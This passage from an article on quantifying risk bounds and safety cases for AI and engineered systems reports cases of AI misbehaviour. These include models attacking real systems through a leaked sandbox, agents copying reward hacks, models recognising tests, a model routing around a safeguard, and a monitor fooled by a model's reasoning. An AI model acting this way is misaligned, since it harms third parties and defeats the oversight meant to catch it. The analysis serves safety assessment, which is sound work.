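| Reactors and self-driving cars | Worst case over all beliefs that fit the evidence | Operation without failure | An initial belief, such as 90% that the program is fault-free | 3.9 in 100,000 at the next demand, after 1,000 without failure | Real use, if the demands are real |
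| Gatekeeper for a power grid | Risk of a plan within the world model | Size of forecast errors | The world model is right | One in 11,000 per half hour | Model |
| Cautious guardrail | The guardrail probably never drops the true theory | Probability of each theory | The true theory is on the list | δ + T × c over T actions | Theorem, tried in a simulated game |
| Language model outputs | Limits on the probability of a forbidden response | Share of prompts that are risky | The checker recognises every forbidden response | 9% to 32% on average (toxic text, one model) | Real model, test prompts, short responses |
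| Agents behind a checker | Seven rules hold for runs of any length | Share of attacks missed | File labels, action records and sandbox are right | Under 0.9% of attacks missed | Recorded runs |

The percentages can't be ranked, because they refer to different units and different harms. Only the reactor method can start from real operation, and its bound depends heavily on the assessor's initial belief.

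Some assumptions are also easier to check than others. An engineer can measure whether a drone's position is accurate to within 30 centimetres, but there is no such measurement for whether a list of theories contains the true one. The remaining assumptions, about surroundings, independence and whether tests are representative, appear in most of the cases, and recent evidence is relevant to all of them.

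### Surroundings that differ from their description

Each argument relies on a description of the system's surroundings, whether a Scenic program, a Markov chain or a set of file labels. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which such a description was wrong. Its Claude models were told in the instructions for cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

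An analyst would give a small failure probability to the assumption that a test network is isolated. But these failures all occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, in seven runs involving four different models. A failure rate averaged over every test would have been far too high for most tests and far too low for that partner's.

The incidents also show why the probability of harm after an assumption fails must be measured separately. The network leaked during tests that told the models to attack, so multiplying the chance of a leak by the chance that a model attacks a real company in ordinary use would wrongly give a tiny probability of harm. Anthropic found that the models also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In replays of the most serious incident, strengthening that evidence hardly changed the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

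Pre-release audits had not predicted any of this. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The first search for failures covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and it missed one of the four incidents. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity. Under the 3/n rule, every overlooked failure counts as a success, so a bound based on such records also depends on how well the search finds failures.

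### Failures that spread between agents

Several of the calculations would give much lower risks if failures were independent. The voting programs showed that separately written software can fail on the same inputs. AI agents can also fail together because they read one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat.

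Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of one model, and planted a single cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison alone doesn't prove that cheating spread, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its neighbours too. The team experiments are stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what the agents saw in them.

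Suppose a company gives a task to three agents and is safe as long as at least one of them is honest. If each agent cheats on 7% of tasks, independently of the others, all three cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. If instead the second and third agents see an accepted cheat and each copy it 94% of the time, all three cheat in about 6% of tasks, 180 times as often.

The union bound doesn't solve this problem, because the individual failure rates change. If three agents each cheat at a rate of 7%, the chance that any of them cheats is at most 21%, but in the networks a single agent with a cheating neighbour cheated more often than that. Developers therefore have to measure the rates while the agents work together. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others.

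Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more, keeping cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

How far these results extend is uncertain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

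Agents copying one another can invalidate estimates of how often they attempt a violation, but no amount of copying affects a proof that covers every possible action, like the one behind Tether.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a drone, which behaves the same way whether or not its flight is a test, a language model may behave differently when tested, because it can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

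The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some cases. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which stated awareness had little effect.

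The possible effect on a bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those. If its failure rate in real use is p, its rate in tests is only (1 − r) × p, so the bound from n clean tests rises from 3/n to

3 / (n × (1 − r)).

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them as tests, about one in 550 if it recognises 45%, and one in 10 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

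Developers can't read r directly from what a model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for its predecessor. The share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

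Tests can also overestimate risk. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every one of those runs, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. It was right, so these rates may be higher than they would be on real systems. But a model can also wrongly conclude this about a real situation, as the original incident shows.

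### When an adversary or the system chooses the inputs

A failure rate is an average over the operating distribution, and an adversary replaces that distribution with another. Suppose a million random two-word prompts produce no forbidden response, and the vocabulary has 150,000 words. By the 3/n rule, at most three prompts in a million are bad. But there are 22.5 billion possible prompts, so up to 67,500 of them could be bad. A user who finds one can make the system fail every time. The sample therefore bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn the same way, not for prompts an adversary chooses.

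A bound can be adjusted for a limited change of inputs. If no input becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the tests, each term in the average grows by a factor of at most K, and so does the risk. With a bound of 0.1% and a K of 10, the risk is at most 1%. If an attacker always sends the same rare prompt, K may be in the billions.

When proofs cover only some conditions, an adversary who could send the drone only into the uncovered ones would raise its risk bound from 0.19% to the 0.40% measured there, as long as the exact scenes remained random. If the adversary could also choose the scene, the tests would give no bound. The proofs would still hold for the conditions they cover, but only if the adversary couldn't break the sensor guarantees, for instance by jamming satellite reception.

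This can happen without a malicious outsider. The grid planner chooses the verifier's inputs when it searches for cheap plans, and an agent can do the same with a checker. In Anthropic's replays, an existing safeguard blocked many of one model's actions, and the model often tried a similar action another way. A miss rate measured on first attempts therefore doesn't apply to later ones.

The usual remedy is to prove that a property holds for all inputs in some set, but the set has to include the inputs an attacker would really use. *Science of Safe AI* criticizes robustness research for often using narrow and artificial threats. For example, attacks on image classifiers typically make tiny changes to pixels, whereas real cameras face rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

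### Doubt about the argument itself

Even if every stated assumption holds, the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument is sound. The full risk is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an analysis gives a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk is one in 100 if it is. The total is

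10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so improving the calculated figure to one in a trillion would change nothing. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the risk after a flaw at one in 1,000 as well, which gives about one in a million.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also describe a safety analysis for a US particle collider, which put the chance of a catastrophe below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the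 analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety analysis doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

When the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about it tends to raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Doubt could equally well lower the estimate if the calculated risk were near 50%.

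This doubt hardly matters for most of the results in the table. It would raise the drone's bound from 0.19% to 0.191%, for example. But it is decisive for claims like those in aviation, and for any claim that an AI system is almost certain never to cause a disaster. The braking study's logs conflict with its sensor assumptions, which suggests that one in 1,000 may be too optimistic for new methods.

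Unlike a wet road, a flaw in an argument is present either every time the argument is used or never. In the example, there is a 99.9% probability that the argument has no flaw, so the total risk over 1,000 uses is about one in 1,000. Adding up the separate risks would overstate it as one in 100.

The figure of one in 100 for a flawed argument also needs justification. If nothing is known about the system once the argument fails, the analyst must assume that harm is certain, and the total is one in 1,000. Strigini therefore values "backup" arguments, which support a weaker bound even if the main claim is wrong. The hundredfold improvement here comes entirely from the backup, which must not depend on the same facts as the main argument. Strigini notes that the benefit of a backup fades as the system's record of safe operation grows.

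### Where confidence figures come from

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases, and some researchers want to attach a probability to each step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this on part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In that part, the main claim is that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer can detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on seven components, such as the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day.

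They calculated confidence in the whole case in two ways. One adds up the doubts about each component, as the union bound does, and the other multiplies the confidences, which assumes independence. For 95% confidence in the whole case, the doubts about the seven components may add up to only 5%, so each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplication gives almost the same answer. With less demanding figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, multiplication left 20% confidence in the whole case and adding the doubts left no confidence. A complete safety case would have many more components.

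Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models for the individual probabilities. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's answers. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over a private guess. But it can still give a wrong answer every time, and models trained on much the same text may share their mistakes.

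Critics say such figures are essentially invented. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results in practice, and showed that the techniques can give implausible results. For example, averaging a claim held with 95% confidence and one held with 50% gives 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new. A safety engineer interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) imagined two assessors choosing totally different numbers and asked, "and then who do we trust?" *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate the figures to create "an illusion of rigor".

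The two calculations that Barrett and colleagues used come from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either one for general use, because both give very low confidence and largely ignore how the argument works. In their new method, claims that cover the same concern in different ways can raise confidence, while claims that divide up the concerns contribute a weighted average. They consider the ten-part example contrived, since evidence for a tenth of a claim would normally deserve less confidence than evidence for the whole. They also assess the logic before calculating anything, so a claim that reviewers only half believe would stop the process.

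They defend using numbers on the grounds that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They admit that the Challenger disaster is evidence against using numbers, because managers relied on precise risk figures while engineers had serious doubts about the seals.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that causing such harm would require the ability to act covertly as well as the most skilled humans. The six reviewers replied that a single faulty update had crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without anyone acting covertly. The published case also left unclear where the company would use the model and how long the argument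 would remain valid. A high confidence figure for that premise would have made the case look stronger without strengthening it.

The figures seem useful for finding the weakest step and deciding where more evidence would help most. They can't replace a measured failure rate, and an assessor who enters one of them into Ord and colleagues' formula should show the result for several values.

### Watching the assumptions in use

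Some assumptions are far easier to monitor than others. The table suggests what operators could watch and how they might respond.

| Assumption | What operators can watch | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and sensors perform as stated | Deceleration at each hard stop, disagreement between sensors | Drive more slowly, keep a larger gap |
| Conditions arise as often as in the tests | Counts of rain, wind and darkness | Recalculate the bound |
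| The sandbox is sealed | Any connection to an outside address | Halt the run |
| Agents fail independently | The same violation by several agents | Separate the agents, clear the shared record |
| Tests represent real use | Violations in a sample of real runs | Withdraw the figure based on tests |
| Nobody is searching for bad inputs | Repeated blocked attempts | Suspend the user or agent |
| The argument is sound | Accidents and near misses | Ask outsiders to review it |

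The assumptions in the lower rows are harder to monitor, because operators see the evidence late or have to judge what it means. Even counting failures takes time. Suppose an assumption should fail at most once in 10,000 uses, and operators raise the alarm if it fails three times within 3,000. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 0.4%. But if the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance that they raise the alarm within those 3,000 uses is only 58%.

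A monitor can also share the system's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Checking for an internet connection doesn't require judging whether the environment is simulated. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly connects to the internet.

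Halting is the right response when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for an agent that edits files. An aircraft in flight or a power grid needs a backup controller instead, and the backup must not rely on the assumption that failed. If a wet road has halved a car's braking force, a backup controller designed for full braking force is no help. *Science of Safe AI* lists safe defaults and fail-safe modes among current approaches, but treats how to make systems degrade gracefully as an open question.

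When an assumption fails, the risk bound has to be dealt with as well as the machine. The old figure no longer applies, and operators need to know that before they next use the system. *Defeater Cards* recommends writing down the assumptions behind each judgement so that reviewers can reassess it when circumstances change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using measured indicators of safety to update confidence in a safety argument while the system runs. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case asked for something simpler, a statement of which observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

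None of this works for a danger that nobody knows how to look for. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example, the developer can't test a model for unknown types of attack, so the argument relies on monitoring after release, which might not recognise them. Even if it does, the plan allows a day to detect the attack, five days to revise the safety case and a day to take the model offline, so the argument has to show that a week of such attacks would be tolerable. The argument also can't apply to a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies.
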